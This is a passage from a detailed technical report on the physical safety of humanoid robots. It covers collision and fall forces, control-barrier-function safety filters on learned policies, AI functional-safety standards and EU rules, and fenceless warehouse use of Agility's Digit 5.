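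The drive matters because gears multiply a motor's inertia by the square of the gear ratio. Suppose a motor's rotor has a moment of inertia of 0.00005 kg m² and drives a joint through a 100:1 gearbox. At a point 0.5 m from the joint, the rotor alone adds 2 kg to the arm's effective mass. With a 10:1 ratio it adds only 0.02 kg.

A springy joint can also separate the motor's inertia from the limb during a collision, but the benefit is limited. Haddadin and colleagues found that the force peak in a head impact lasted only 6 to 10 milliseconds, and that the ordinary flexibility of their arm's gears and sensors already separated the motor's inertia from the limb. Making the joints even softer barely reduced the impact. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2008) also report that even instant collision detection would not have reduced the injury measures for very rigid head impacts. The remaining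 factors are the limb's mass and the softness of its surface. In Paez-Granados and Billard's simulations, a rubber-like surface cut the HIC by up to 93 per cent.

NEO, a home humanoid from 1X, combines these features. 1X says it weighs about 30 kg and has a soft outer body and motors that move the joints by pulling on tendons. This design should make blows from its arms much milder, but the mass and type of drive aren't enough to determine the contact force. A buyer or regulator would still need force and pressure measurements for each part of the robot that can hit someone, at the speeds its software can command.

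Falls are much harder to make safe by reducing the robot's weight. A 30 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 0.6 m still releases 177 J. If the toppling pole in the earlier example weighed 30 kg instead of 35, it would hit a standing adult's chest with about 1,260 N instead of 1,330. It would have to weigh about 1 kg for weight reduction alone to bring the force down to 280 N.

Padding could in principle do more. For the 35 kg pole, an ideal pad that crushed at a constant 280 N would need to be at least 12 cm thick, about ten times as thick as the 12 mm sample in the drop tests. Inflatable covers can be that thick, but *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* notes that they restrict movement and trap the motors' heat. Airbags take up less room until they inflate, but they work only once and protect only in certain directions.

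## Enforcing fixed limits on a learned policy

A cobot can stay within its limits even if its motion program contains a serious mistake, because a separate safety controller of known reliability monitors the arm's position, speed and force. The controller stops the arm if any of them exceeds its limit.

The same argument could apply to a learned policy. An engineer can't inspect the weights, the huge set of numbers that training produces, but a separate safety layer could confine the robot's movements anyway. The argument needs four premises:

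1. The safety layer can measure everything the limit depends on, such as distance and speed.
2. From every state that the safety layer permits, some command keeps the robot within the limit.
3. The safety layer keeps working when the policy or its computer fails.
4. Someone has established how often the safety layer itself fails dangerously.

A bolted arm meets these premises because its joint sensors measure speed and its brakes can stop it at any moment. Whether a humanoid meets them depends on the limit. Capping arm speed requires little more than joint sensors. Keeping a separation distance also requires a sensor that detects people, and no cap on commands can guarantee that the robot won't fall.

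### How a safety filter works

A safety layer that can only stop the robot will interrupt its work often. A safety filter instead changes the policy's commands just enough to keep them within the limit. It repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The policy proposes a command, such as a velocity for the hand.
2. The filter calculates the safety margin, h. This could be the distance to the nearest person minus the required separation.
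3. The filter checks whether the command would shrink the margin too quickly.
4. If the command is acceptable, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it sends the closest command that is acceptable.

Many filters use a control barrier function (CBF) to define "too quickly". The margin h is positive on the safe side of the limit and zero at the limit, and every command must satisfy:

ḣ ≥ −γh

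Here ḣ is the rate at which the margin changes, and γ is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. The condition lets the margin shrink quickly when it is large, but not at all once it reaches zero. A robot that starts with a positive margin and always satisfies the condition never crosses the limit.

Suppose the required separation is 0.5 m and γ is 2 per second. The robot may approach at up to 2h m/s if the person stands still, but only at up to 2h − 1.6 m/s if the person walks toward it at 1.6 m/s.

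| Distance (m) | Margin h (m) | Permitted speed, person still (m/s) | Permitted speed, person approaching (m/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −1.6 |

If the policy proposes 1.5 m/s when a motionless person is 1 m away, the filter reduces the command to 1.0 m/s. If the person is instead walking toward the robot, the robot has to back away at 0.6 m/s or more. If it can't, the filter has no permitted command to send.

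The example also assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. For a real robot, the margin has to allow for braking.

### A filter for the ISO 10218 separation limit

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* describes a filter that predicts how close the arm would come to a person if the arm reacted and braked to a stop, then subtracts a fixed minimum distance of 0.25 m to get the safety margin. A camera tracks 18 points on the person's body, and the controller repeats the calculation 500 times a second.

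The researchers compared two versions of the filter with a conventional rule, which assumes that the person is always approaching at 1.6 m/s. With the study's reaction time of 0.15 seconds and deceleration of 2.5 m/s², the rule lets the arm move at up to 0.56 m/s when the person is 1 m away and hardly at all at 0.5 m. Both versions of the filter instead use the person's measured speed and acceleration. One could only push the arm off its path, while the other could also slow the arm and limited how far it strayed.

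In simulations lasting 15,000 seconds, the arm repeated a pick-and-place task:

| Controller | Laps completed | Path points reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional rule | 41 | 100% |
| Filter that only deflects the arm | 994 | 62.9% |
| Filter that also slows the arm | 789 | 92.9% |

The arm completed 19 times as many laps under the version that slows it as under the conventional rule. Much of that gain presumably comes from replacing a worst-case assumption with a measurement, so a person who suddenly lunges forward has less protection. The 0.25 m minimum has to cover such sudden movements.

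In a recorded test on a real UR10e, the predicted distance sometimes fell below the minimum while the arm was still moving toward the person, because the arm couldn't reverse as quickly as the filter required. The paper nevertheless concludes that its framework "mathematically guarantees safety". That is true only of a model in which the arm can always produce the acceleration the filter requires.

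The calculation also overran its 2-millisecond time slot in 0.0004 per cent of cycles, or about seven times an hour. After an overrun, the arm repeats its last command. One repeat is harmless, but a safety assessor would want to know whether many could occur in a row.

This study tested a filter with ISO's limit on an arm that followed a programmed path, so the results don't show how well the filter would work with a learned policy.

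### Tests on learned policies

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) tested a filter on a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The arm did tabletop tasks near an object it was not supposed to disturb. The filter modelled the gripper, wrist and forearm as five ellipsoids and kept them away from another ellipsoid around the object.

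In *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots*, Morton, Mohnot and Pavone (2026) filtered two learned policies that make a Unitree G1 copy human movements. In one test, the human crossed their arms, which made the robot's arms collide with each other. In the other, the robot made a karate chop toward a table that its hand was not allowed to reach. The results table covers one of the two policies, with filters on both its input and its output.

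| Test | Measure | Without filter | With filter | Task success, without and with filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agarwal, simulated arm | Runs that disturbed the object | 65.6% | 27.3% | 62.9%, 61.4% |
| Agarwal, real arm | Runs that touched the object | 11 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 13 of 16, 11 of 16 |
| Morton and colleagues, crossed arms | Time in violation | 37.6% | 0.02% | Not given |
| Morton and colleagues, karate chop | Time in violation | 20.6% | 0.05% | Not given |

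Agarwal's simulation used a strict test, counting a run as a collision if the object moved by more than 1 mm. When only runs in which the robot touched the object are counted, the filter cut the rate from 53.9 to 13.2 per cent. That is a large improvement, but about one run in eight still ended in contact. The objects also moved at no more than 50 mm/s, while ISO assumes that people walk 32 times as fast. At that speed, a person walks 40 cm in the quarter of a second between the filter's updates of the object's position.

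Morton and colleagues got much lower violation rates partly because their filter had the table's exact position. They also found that filtering only the movement the policy had to copy wasn't enough, because the hand still overshot and spent 12.6 per cent of the time past the limit. Filtering the policy's output reduced this to 0.28 per cent. On a real G1, filtering the output alone still allowed small violations in fast movements, so they recommend filtering both the movement to be copied and the output.

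Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, put a filter between a human operator and the arms of a G1 humanoid. The robot had to operate one electrical switch without touching the one next to it. The operator reported success in 10 of 12 rounds, and the robot never operated the wrong switch. In a separate simulated task, the robot finished safely in all nine trials with the filter and in five of nine without it. These results are encouraging, but the samples are very small. Never operating the wrong switch in 12 rounds is compatible with an error rate of up to 22 per cent. The filter also mapped the scene only once, before the work began, so it could not have protected someone who walked up later.

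Filters can make a robot fail at its task in new ways. On Agarwal's benchmark with stationary objects, adding a filter raised the share of runs that avoided the object but did not finish the task from 1.5 to 21.9 per cent. *VLPSA* (2026), which describes a filter for a robot's whole body, reports failures in which the policy kept trying to pick up an object that the filter prevented it from touching. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), the filter occasionally pushed a policy into situations unlike its training data, which lowered task success. Such failures mostly make a fixed arm less productive, but an unfamiliar situation could also cause a humanoid to lose its balance.

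### When no command is allowed

The filters differ most in what they do when they can't find an acceptable command.

| Filter | Response |
| --- | --- |
| ISO 10218 filter on the UR10e | Brakes as hard as possible |
| Liu and colleagues | Holds the arm where it is |
| Morton and colleagues | Relaxes the limit, with a large penalty for exceeding it |
| Agarwal | Sends the policy's original command |

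Agarwal's choice removes the protection when it may be needed most. No machine safety function could work that way. Agarwal accepts this, treats the lower collision rate as an experimental result rather than a guarantee, and lists a safe fallback as future work.

Braking is a good fallback for a bolted arm, but a walking robot may fall if it brakes too hard. In an example from Morton and colleagues, an obstacle moves toward a robot that is standing still, and a collision is unavoidable if the filter has to keep both feet planted. They added a simpler filter that determines when the robot should step away, and describe this filter as safe in most cases but without a firm guarantee.

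A CBF also checks only the next instant. Morton and colleagues simulated a robot walking under a bar at head height. The filter allowed the robot to avoid the bar by bending backward or crouching forward, but bending backward made the robot unstable. A human operator can choose the right movement in advance, but an autonomous robot would need another layer of software to do so, and that layer would also affect safety.

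One response is to add balance to the filter's constraints. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) does this on TOCABI, a 1.8 m humanoid of about 100 kg. Its experiments include balancing on one leg and keeping both hands inside a boundary during tai chi movements. This approach is sensible but works only while the filter correctly estimates which feet are on the ground and how well they grip. Morton and colleagues tested their output filter only with both feet on the ground, and the filter doesn't account for pushes that could make the robot fall.

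Liu and colleagues avoided the conflict by filtering only the arms while the robot stood still, leaving the legs under an unfiltered balance policy. This could be a good way to limit the arms' speed and reach, but it offers no protection if the robot topples.

### Models, sensors and shared faults

A filter needs a model of the robot to predict how each command will change the margin. Morton and colleagues list delays, sensor noise, friction and wrong values for the robot's mass as reasons a filter performs worse on hardware than in simulation. A warehouse robot's mass changes every time it picks up a box. *VLPSA* reports that contact with an object can also push the robot off the velocity the filter assumes. The model is therefore least reliable during contact, when the force limits matter most.

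Engineers can compensate by adding a margin for the largest error they expect, much as ISO 13855 adds allowances to the separation distance, but they have to know how large the error can get. In one of Agarwal's conditions, the filter's estimate of the object's position was off by about 5 cm. The filter reduced collisions from 46 to 22.4 per cent, and giving it the object's exact shape and position reduced them only to 18.4 per cent. Most of the remaining collisions must have had other causes. Two possible causes are that the elbow and upper arm were unprotected and that the filter only approximately predicted how each part of the arm would move.

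Finding a person is harder than modelling the robot, and the detector may be a learned network. Agarwal's filter used a vision-language model to name the object to avoid. In 6 of 624 runs, the model gave a plausible but wrong name, and the filter protected the wrong object. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compared filters given exact information about the scene with filters that worked from images. The image-based filters completed fewer tasks, and their collision rates remained high on two of the tasks.

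A safety-rated laser scanner avoids this problem because it reacts to any object, whether or not it is a person. That works for a zone around the robot that should be empty, but not for a robot's hand reaching into a box, because the box itself would trigger a stop. Certified cameras may eventually help. According to the ISO 10218 filter study, systems with certified real-time tracking of people have begun to reach the market since the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published a specification for vision-based protective devices in 2022.

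Even an accurate filter gives little protection if it fails when the policy does. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the policy's attention, meaning which parts of the image most influence its output, to identify the object the robot is about to pick up. The filter then removes that object from its list of obstacles. This saves computation, but if the policy mistook someone's hand for a cup, the filter could stop protecting the hand. Agarwal's real robot arm used one external camera and one laptop for both the policy and the filter, so a fault in the camera or the laptop could disable both.

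*CBF-RL* (2025) goes further, using a CBF only while training a humanoid to climb stairs and running the finished policy without a filter. The researchers argue that a policy that always has a filter may never learn to respect the limit. Such training could reduce how often a filter has to intervene. But on its own it leaves no separate part to enforce the limit, so the original argument no longer applies.

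### Unrated computers and software updates

Researchers usually run these filters on ordinary computers. The ISO 10218 filter ran in Python on a desktop processor, and Agarwal's ran on a laptop. Neither setup has a performance level. The engineers at the Siemens test cell had the same problem with the G1's onboard computer.

The problem looks solvable because a filter needs far less computing power than the policy. Agarwal's filter took at most 2.2 milliseconds in 99 per cent of steps, while each call to the policy typically took 177 milliseconds. Morton and colleagues tested three methods, and all of them ran more than 50 times a second, the policy's update rate, even on a small embedded computer. A company could plausibly rewrite such a filter for a safety-rated controller.

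A manufacturer could also leave the filter on an ordinary computer and have a safety-rated controller check the resulting movement. Checking whether a hand is moving faster than 0.5 m/s takes much less code than finding the best permitted command, as the filter does. If the filter fails, the safety-rated controller stops the robot. This is essentially how a cobot works, and it is probably the most practical design for the arms of a standing humanoid. For the whole robot, the design still depends on a stop that doesn't cause a fall.

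The limit should stay in place after a software update, even if the new version of the policy behaves differently from the one engineers tested, because the filter doesn't depend on the policy's weights. Agarwal's results partly support this. A faster configuration of the same policy raised the rate of collisions with moving objects only from 22.4 to 22.9 per cent with the filter on, but task success fell by 4.2 percentage points and collisions with stationary objects rose by 1.75 points.

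A speed cap with a rated stop should therefore remain valid after an update, provided the robot's hardware stays the same. But the maker would have to measure the collision rate again after each significant update, because it depends on how often the policy gets into situations that the filter can't handle.

### Functional-safety documents on AI

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report with the number TR 5469, covers three uses of AI:

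- AI inside a safety function
- a safety function without AI that protects people from equipment controlled by AI
- AI as a tool for designing safety functions

A rated controller that caps a learned policy's speed is an example of the second use. If the controller relies on a learned network to find people, that network becomes part of the safety function, and its reliability matters as much as the controller's.

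Nemko's *ISO/IEC TR 5469* explains that the report gives guidance rather than mandatory requirements and is a foundation for a technical specification, TS 22440. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 of the specification will set requirements for the same three uses, alongside existing functional-safety standards. DIN's project began in February 2025. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* contains examples and was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

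ISO also has guidance for machine builders on machine learning, a report called ISO/TR 22100-5. BSI's *Safety of machinery. Relationship with ISO 12100* describes the report as covering machinery whose machine learning acts within specific limits. The report excludes the hardest cases, which are safety-related sensors and control systems that use AI. A company can therefore use it to assess a learned policy kept within those limits, but not a learned person detector that helps enforce them.

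### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation will replace the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). A European Parliament summary lists six product categories that need third-party assessment. Two of them involve machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensures a safety function, one covering separate safety components and the other covering machines with such systems built in.

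The regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. Cristal Standards (2025) points out that the term could cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or also the much more common ones that stop learning before sale. A humanoid whose maker retrains it every month and sends out the new version falls between the two. On the narrow reading, a maker could avoid the compulsory assessment by freezing the network's weights, even though a frozen detector can still miss a person.

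The European Union also removed machinery from the direct scope of most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI, effective 27 July 2026. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, high-risk AI that meets standards written for the AI Act is presumed to meet the matching machinery requirements.

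Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the change because workers could be seriously injured or killed if an AI system that protects them fails. EUROGIP sees the change as a reorganisation of the requirements but agrees that the outcome depends on what the Commission writes. The Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements apply in any case, but the detailed AI requirements could arrive more than 18 months after the regulation starts to apply, and companies may sell many humanoids in that time.

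The amended AI Act also defines safety components broadly, to include any component that is intended to protect people or whose failure endangers them. A humanoid's learned balance policy could well meet that definition, even if its maker regards it only as a way of walking.

### Should a learned component carry a safety function?

Michael Bearman takes the strict position in EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026). Sharif (2026), in *Rethinking robotic safety*, wants AI perception to work with a "deterministic safety kernel", which would behave predictably even when the AI is wrong. Sharif co-runs 3Laws, which has a commercial interest in new approaches to robot safety. Determinism alone doesn't solve the problem, because a network with fixed weights can give the same answer whenever it sees the same image and still miss the person in it.

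The main argument for allowing learned components is that a humanoid working close to people has to tell a hand from a box, which simple sensors can't do. TR 5469 and the Machinery Regulation both allow for AI in safety functions, although the regulation requires outside assessment for some of it.

It is hard to prove that a learned component is reliable enough. Performance level d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A company would need about three million hours without such a failure to show this with 95 per cent confidence by testing alone. A thousand robots running day and night would take about four months to log those hours, and the company might have to start again after retraining the network. If a robot meets people ten times an hour, its detector could miss no more than one person in ten million encounters to stay within the limit. The experiments on learned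 policies described above had between a handful and a few thousand runs.

Sharif suggests combining several cheap sensors instead of using expensive safety-rated ones. If two detectors each miss one person in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss only one person in a million. But two networks trained on similar images may both fail to recognise someone crouching behind a box, in which case the second detector adds little.

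For ordinary software, engineers rely more on strict rules for writing, reviewing and checking code than on test hours. TS 22440 may eventually provide comparable rules for learned components. Until then, a learned detector is safest as an addition to a rated sensor. The detector could slow the robot early when it recognises a person, while the rated sensor still triggers the final stop.

That division works for detecting people, but not for balance. If a humanoid uses a learned policy to balance, the rated sensor can only request the stop, and the policy has to carry it out without letting the robot fall. Anyone who believes AI should never be responsible for safety would therefore have to keep people out of the robot's reach whenever it is standing.

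## Warehouse humanoids working without a fence

Warehouses currently keep people out of a humanoid's reach in case it falls. Agility Robotics says all its deployed Digit humanoids work behind physical barriers. At a site in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by the logistics company GXO, Digit transfers plastic totes from mobile robots to conveyors. It has moved more than 100,000 totes there, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026).

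A warehouse is probably closer to a cobot's usual surroundings than any other place where companies want to use humanoids. The people are adults whom the employer can train, the floors are mostly flat, and the employer assesses the risks before the robot starts work. If numeric limits can't protect people from a humanoid in a warehouse, they are unlikely to work elsewhere.

### What the fence does and what it costs

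With a fence, the robot doesn't need to recognise people or keep its distance from them. A switch on the gate can stop it when someone enters. McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* describes the barriers as about waist high. That height is enough to show people where not to walk, but a tall robot right beside the barrier could still topple partly over it.

Fences also take up a lot of floor. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, argues in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that a warehouse can't hold 150 robots if each one needs a 10-by-20 set of plexiglass walls. If Diez means feet, each cell covers 18.6 m² and 150 of them cover about 2,800 m². GXO also has a plan with Apptronik, another humanoid maker, for up to 1,000 robots, which would need about 18,600 m² at the same cell size. Diez's company sells these robots, and the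 real saving would be smaller because a robot needs some room to work even without walls. Still, a cell for every robot becomes impractical at that scale.

Without the fence, the robot itself has to detect each person early enough to reach a safe state before they arrive, and stay in that state while they are close. In McKinsey's example, a humanoid coming down an aisle toward someone must first recognise that it is approaching a person rather than a pillar, and then power off parts of itself so that it can't endanger them.

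Agility calls its goal "cooperative safety", which means that a robot shares a space with people without barriers but keeps a safe distance from them. In a Tech Briefs interview before Digit 5 came out, Melonee Wise of Agility distinguished this from collaborative safety, in which a person and a robot can touch the same piece at the same time, and said that no humanoid was cooperatively safe yet. Cooperative safety is close to what ISO calls speed and separation monitoring, so it depends on the separation distance rather than the pain thresholds.

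### Digit 5

Agility Robotics announced Digit 5 on 15 September 2026 in *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (2026). The robot is 1.81 m tall, weighs 129 kg and can lift 22.7 kg. An earlier Digit weighed about 65 kg.

Because of that weight, people and the robot more or less have to keep apart. In the toppling-pole model used earlier for a 35 kg robot, a robot of Digit 5's height and weight that falls against a standing adult's chest produces a peak force of about 2,400 N, compared with ISO's impact limit of 280 N. Walking upright into the chest at 1 m/s would produce about 840 N, and the robot would have to slow to 0.33 m/s to meet the limit. The model is crude at such high forces, but its estimate for a fall would have to be more than eight times too high for the fall to meet the limit.

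Digit 5 detects people, signals with lights and sounds that it is about to move, and has a safety controller separate from its main control system. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026) that this controller starts a graded response as soon as someone enters the danger range. Depending on the situation, the robot avoids the person, stops or sits down.

Person detection is the most important addition, because earlier Digits had none. *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026) describes it as proprietary AI that spots humans and triggers stops or evasive movements. The AI is therefore part of the safety function. It will run on IGX Thor, a computer from the chipmaker NVIDIA. NVIDIA also has an inspection lab, which ANAB, an American accreditation body, has judged competent to evaluate robotic AI systems. The accreditation does not show whether Digit 5 would pass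 an inspection, and the lab belongs to one of the robot's suppliers.

Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility, says that safety decisions happen on the robot, so the safety controller can act without a cloud connection. This should keep the robot from falling over as the early Digit did when it lost contact with its external controller.

Agility is also adding devices outside the robot, made by FORT Robotics. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a pendant that lets a supervisor stop a robot immediately. Another system extends what the robot can detect beyond its own sensors. FORT Robotics (2026) uses external sensors to change how the robot behaves, an approach it calls "Outside-In Safety".

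FORT Robotics' *FORT Wireless E-Stop Pro* describes a wearable stop device whose commands are certified to SIL 3, roughly equivalent to performance level e. It isn't clear that Digit 5 will use this model. Even if it does, the certificate covers only the stop command, not the robot's ability to carry it out. The G1 in the Siemens cell had the same weakness.

The public descriptions of Digit 5 explain how the system is arranged but leave out almost every number that a safety engineer would need.

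| Subject | Published | Not published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person detection | AI, several kinds of sensor, onboard computer | Range, share of people missed |
| Separation | "A safe distance" | The distance |
| Response | Avoid, stop or sit | Response time, stopping distance, time to sit |
| Safety controller | Separate and onboard | Performance level |
| External stop | A pendant from FORT | Reliability of the whole chain from button to safe state |
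| Certification | Work with NVIDIA and FORT | Any certificate for Digit 5 |

The safety controller in an earlier Digit met performance level d, but that rating doesn't automatically carry over to a new controller or cover a new person detector. *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)*, from the market blog New Market Pitch, reports that Digit passed a field inspection by an OSHA-recognised laboratory at a customer's site in November 2025. Every Digit worked behind barriers at the time, so the inspection is evidence only about a fenced robot.

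Some of the gaps may reflect the robot's stage of development. Agility expects to give selected customers early access in the first half of 2027 and to start general sales at the end of that year. MoveTheNeedle.news still describes cooperative safety as a development objective. GXO's next two sites, in North Carolina and Tennessee, will start with Digit 4 in early 2027 and switch to Digit 5 later, so they will presumably open with barriers too. Agility reports more than $300 million in orders for Digit 5, but these depend on the robot meeting agreed features and specifications.

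### How early the robot must react

Without Agility's figures, the best available substitutes are those from the Siemens cell. Its longest calculated response time was 1.27 seconds, made up of 0.27 seconds of delays and one second for the G1 to come to a standstill. Suppose Digit 5 has the same delays and slows from 1 m/s to a standstill in one second. The person walks toward it at 1.6 m/s, and the allowances for an outstretched arm and sensor errors total 0.97 m, as in DGUV's example.

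To allow for a fall, the site can add the robot's height to the distance or have the robot sit before the person arrives, which takes another two seconds in this example. The table gives the distance at which the robot must detect the person, both for this robot and for one that walks at 0.5 m/s and slows down at the same rate.

| Response | Robot walking at 1 m/s | Robot walking at 0.5 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
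| Stops, and never falls | 3.8 m | 2.5 m |
| Stops, with room for a fall | 5.6 m | 4.3 m |
| Stops and sits | 7.0 m | 5.7 m |

How the robot should respond to an approaching person depends on the space. On an open floor, the person can walk around a standing robot and stay 2 m away from it. In a 3 m aisle they can't, so the robot has to sit or leave the aisle before they pass. The robot needs the most warning to sit, but once it is seated, the person can come close. Stepping aside works only if there is room and the person doesn't move to the same side.

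Sitting also works well with Digit's category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Once seated, the robot no longer needs that power.

All these distances assume that the robot can see the person coming, but warehouses are full of racks that can block its view. If someone steps out from behind a rack 2 m away, the robot can stop in time, under the same assumptions, only if it is walking at 0.3 m/s or less. If the distance also has to include a fall, 2 m is too short even for a robot standing still. Sensors on the racks or ceiling could give an earlier warning, which seems the best reason for FORT's approach. The sensors would then be part of the safety function, and the robot would have to slow down at every corner whenever it lost contact with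 them.

The robot also loses working time to interruptions. A person who walks straight past at 1.6 m/s is within 7 m of the robot for nearly nine seconds, and the robot might need two more seconds to stand up. If 60 people an hour walk past one at a time, the robot loses about 11 minutes of each hour, compared with less than two minutes if ten people do.

Removing the fence therefore replaces a small permanent exclusion zone with a larger temporary one. A circle with a radius of 5.6 m covers about 98 m², five times the area of Diez's cell, but it needs to be clear of people only while the robot is standing, and other robots can use it. This works well in a quiet storage aisle. At a busy packing station, where somebody is nearly always within 5 m, the robot would hardly work and a fence would be better.

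### The gap between three standards

A humanoid in a warehouse is partly a robot arm and partly a vehicle, and existing standards treat these separately. ISO 10218 covers the arm, its tool and its task, but Part 2 excludes hazards caused by mobility. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, such as automated pallet carriers. It suits machines that can brake and stay upright on their wheels, and it was not meant for arms that pick things up.

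The American standard ANSI/A3 R15.08 comes closer, because it covers industrial mobile robots, including wheeled bases that carry an arm. However, these bases normally stay upright without power. Agility says that experts are writing a separate technical report, TR R15.108, for "dynamically stable" robots, which have to keep balancing. This suggests that R15.08 does not adequately cover the risk of a robot losing its balance.

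An engineer could reasonably start with the separation formula from ISO 13855, the arm requirements from ISO 10218 and the vehicle requirements from ISO 3691-4. However, none of these standards provides a test for whether the robot stays upright after a stop.

### What ISO 25785-1 will cover

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. Agility proposed the standard, according to Automation World, and is helping to lead the group writing it. The company knows more than most about how these robots fail in real work, but it also has an interest in requirements its own robot can meet. Agility argues that a consensus standard is better than each company's private rules because it draws on experience from across the industry.

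The draft covers robots with any number of legs, wheels or arms that travel on the ground in workplaces closed to the public. ISO says that it deals with all significant hazards in intended use and in misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee. Three of its exclusions matter for warehouses:

- It does not cover hazards from extreme climates or freezer applications, so a cold store would need extra work.
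- It does not cover dangerous loads such as acids.
- It does not apply to robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control.

The last exclusion could apply unexpectedly during training. Agility trains some of Digit's skills from demonstrations by remote operators. If an operator controls the robot throughout a demonstration, the standard may not cover it for that session, although it weighs just as much and can fall just as hard.

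The draft is also only Part 1, which covers the robot. ISO plans a separate Part 2 for integration, meaning how a company installs the robot for a particular job. In ISO 10218, the separation formula and the contact limits are both in Part 2. If ISO divides the new standard the same way, warehouses may have to wait for Part 2 to get the numbers they need most.

ISO's summary of the draft contains no numeric limits and does not say whether makers will have to derive their own. A single stopping distance for every balancing robot would be hard to justify, because a 35 kg robot and a 129 kg one stop and fall so differently. The standard seems more likely to specify how makers should measure their robot's stop and what they should publish, as ISO 10218-1 does for arms. It could still limit how often a robot may fall when it stops, which would be more useful than another table of force limits.

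The committee had begun consulting on the draft by June 2026, but ISO gives no publication date. New Market Pitch estimated in 2026 that ratification was three to four years away (2029 or 2030), though it is a weak source and the work could go faster. Even so, Digit 5 will probably go on sale before the standard is finished, leaving its first buyers to rely on their own risk assessments and whatever Agility tells them privately.

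### The IEEE study group and China's standards

The engineering association IEEE also set up a study group on humanoids, which reported in September 2025. It sorted the missing standards into classification, stability and human-robot interaction. Classification comes first because "humanoid" describes a shape, and two robots of the same shape can have very different strength and balance. For stability, the group wanted agreed measures and test methods for robots that balance actively. The lack of these also affected the Siemens tests. The group's job was to recommend which standards others should write, so its report doesn't give engineers a limit to apply.

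China has taken a broader approach. In early 2026, a standards committee under its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a framework for humanoids and embodied AI (AI that controls a physical body). Its six parts cover basic terms, computing, components, complete robots, applications, and safety and ethics. The framework is a plan for a family of standards, so a factory can't use it to calculate a separation distance. ISO 25785-1 covers only safety in industrial workplaces, but it will contain requirements for an actual machine.

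### How far a warehouse meets the four premises

The first premise, that the people near the robot resemble those in the measurements, mostly holds. ISO chose its approach speeds for adults at work, and an employer can forbid running. But some warehouse workers drive forklifts. A forklift at 3 m/s covers 3.8 m in the 1.27 seconds that the robot might take to stop, compared with 2 m for someone on foot. It can also knock over a robot that has stopped correctly. The simplest remedy is to keep forklifts out of the aisles where humanoids walk, which gives up some of the floor space saved by removing the fence.

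A warehouse can partly satisfy the second premise, that someone has tested the worst case. The site can fix the floor surface, the heaviest box and the top walking speed, then test stops from every phase of the robot's step. If Digit 5 holds a 22.7 kg box half a metre in front of its centre of mass, the combined centre moves forward by about 7.5 cm unless the robot leans back. In the earlier example of a balancing robot, the toes were only 10 cm ahead of that centre. Falls are harder to address, and until a maker can show that they are rare enough, the site has to leave room for them or make the robot sit.

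Enforcement by a part of known reliability is the weakest of the four. Digit 5's separate controller is the right design, but it still depends on a learned detector to find the person and on active balance to complete the stop. Agility reports more than 65,000 hours of operation by its robots. Even if no dangerous failure occurred in that time, the record would show only that such failures happen less than about once in 22,000 hours, while performance level d allows fewer than one per million hours. Those hours also came from fenced robots that couldn't detect people, so they don't test the new detector.

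Agility proposes that companies using AI in safety functions measure how well it performs, including whether the system notices its own failures, and keep monitoring it after deployment for unanticipated conditions. Both principles are sensible, but the first would be far more convincing if Agility published its detector's miss rate. Agility plans to expand in Europe in early 2027. If the detector counts as self-evolving, the Machinery Regulation may require an outside assessment of it there.

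A warehouse can satisfy the fourth premise, that someone knows the tasks and surroundings in advance, if the operator accepts a less flexible robot. Agility's fleet software, Arc, lets the operator map the building and define the robot's workflows. Yet Agility is promoting Digit 5 for unloading pallets, tending machines and assembling kits, with grippers that the user can swap. Under ISO's approach to collaborative applications, a new gripper or a substantially different task requires new validation. An operator who approves three tasks and two grippers has a manageable number of combinations to check, up to six, but would spend much of the time testing if the robot had to learn a new job every week.

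For the next few years, therefore, the most defensible way to use a humanoid in a warehouse without a fence is to have it walk slowly in quiet aisles, do a few approved tasks and sit down well before anyone reaches it. A stable wheeled base is still the better choice where it can do the job. Claims Journal likewise calls legged humanoids less predictable and a bigger safety risk near people than comparable robots on wheels.

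## Home humanoids: people and tasks not known in advance

A warehouse operator can decide who enters an aisle and what the robot does there. In a home, a robot may share a room with a toddler, a grandmother with weak bones or a visitor, and someone may give it a new task every few minutes.

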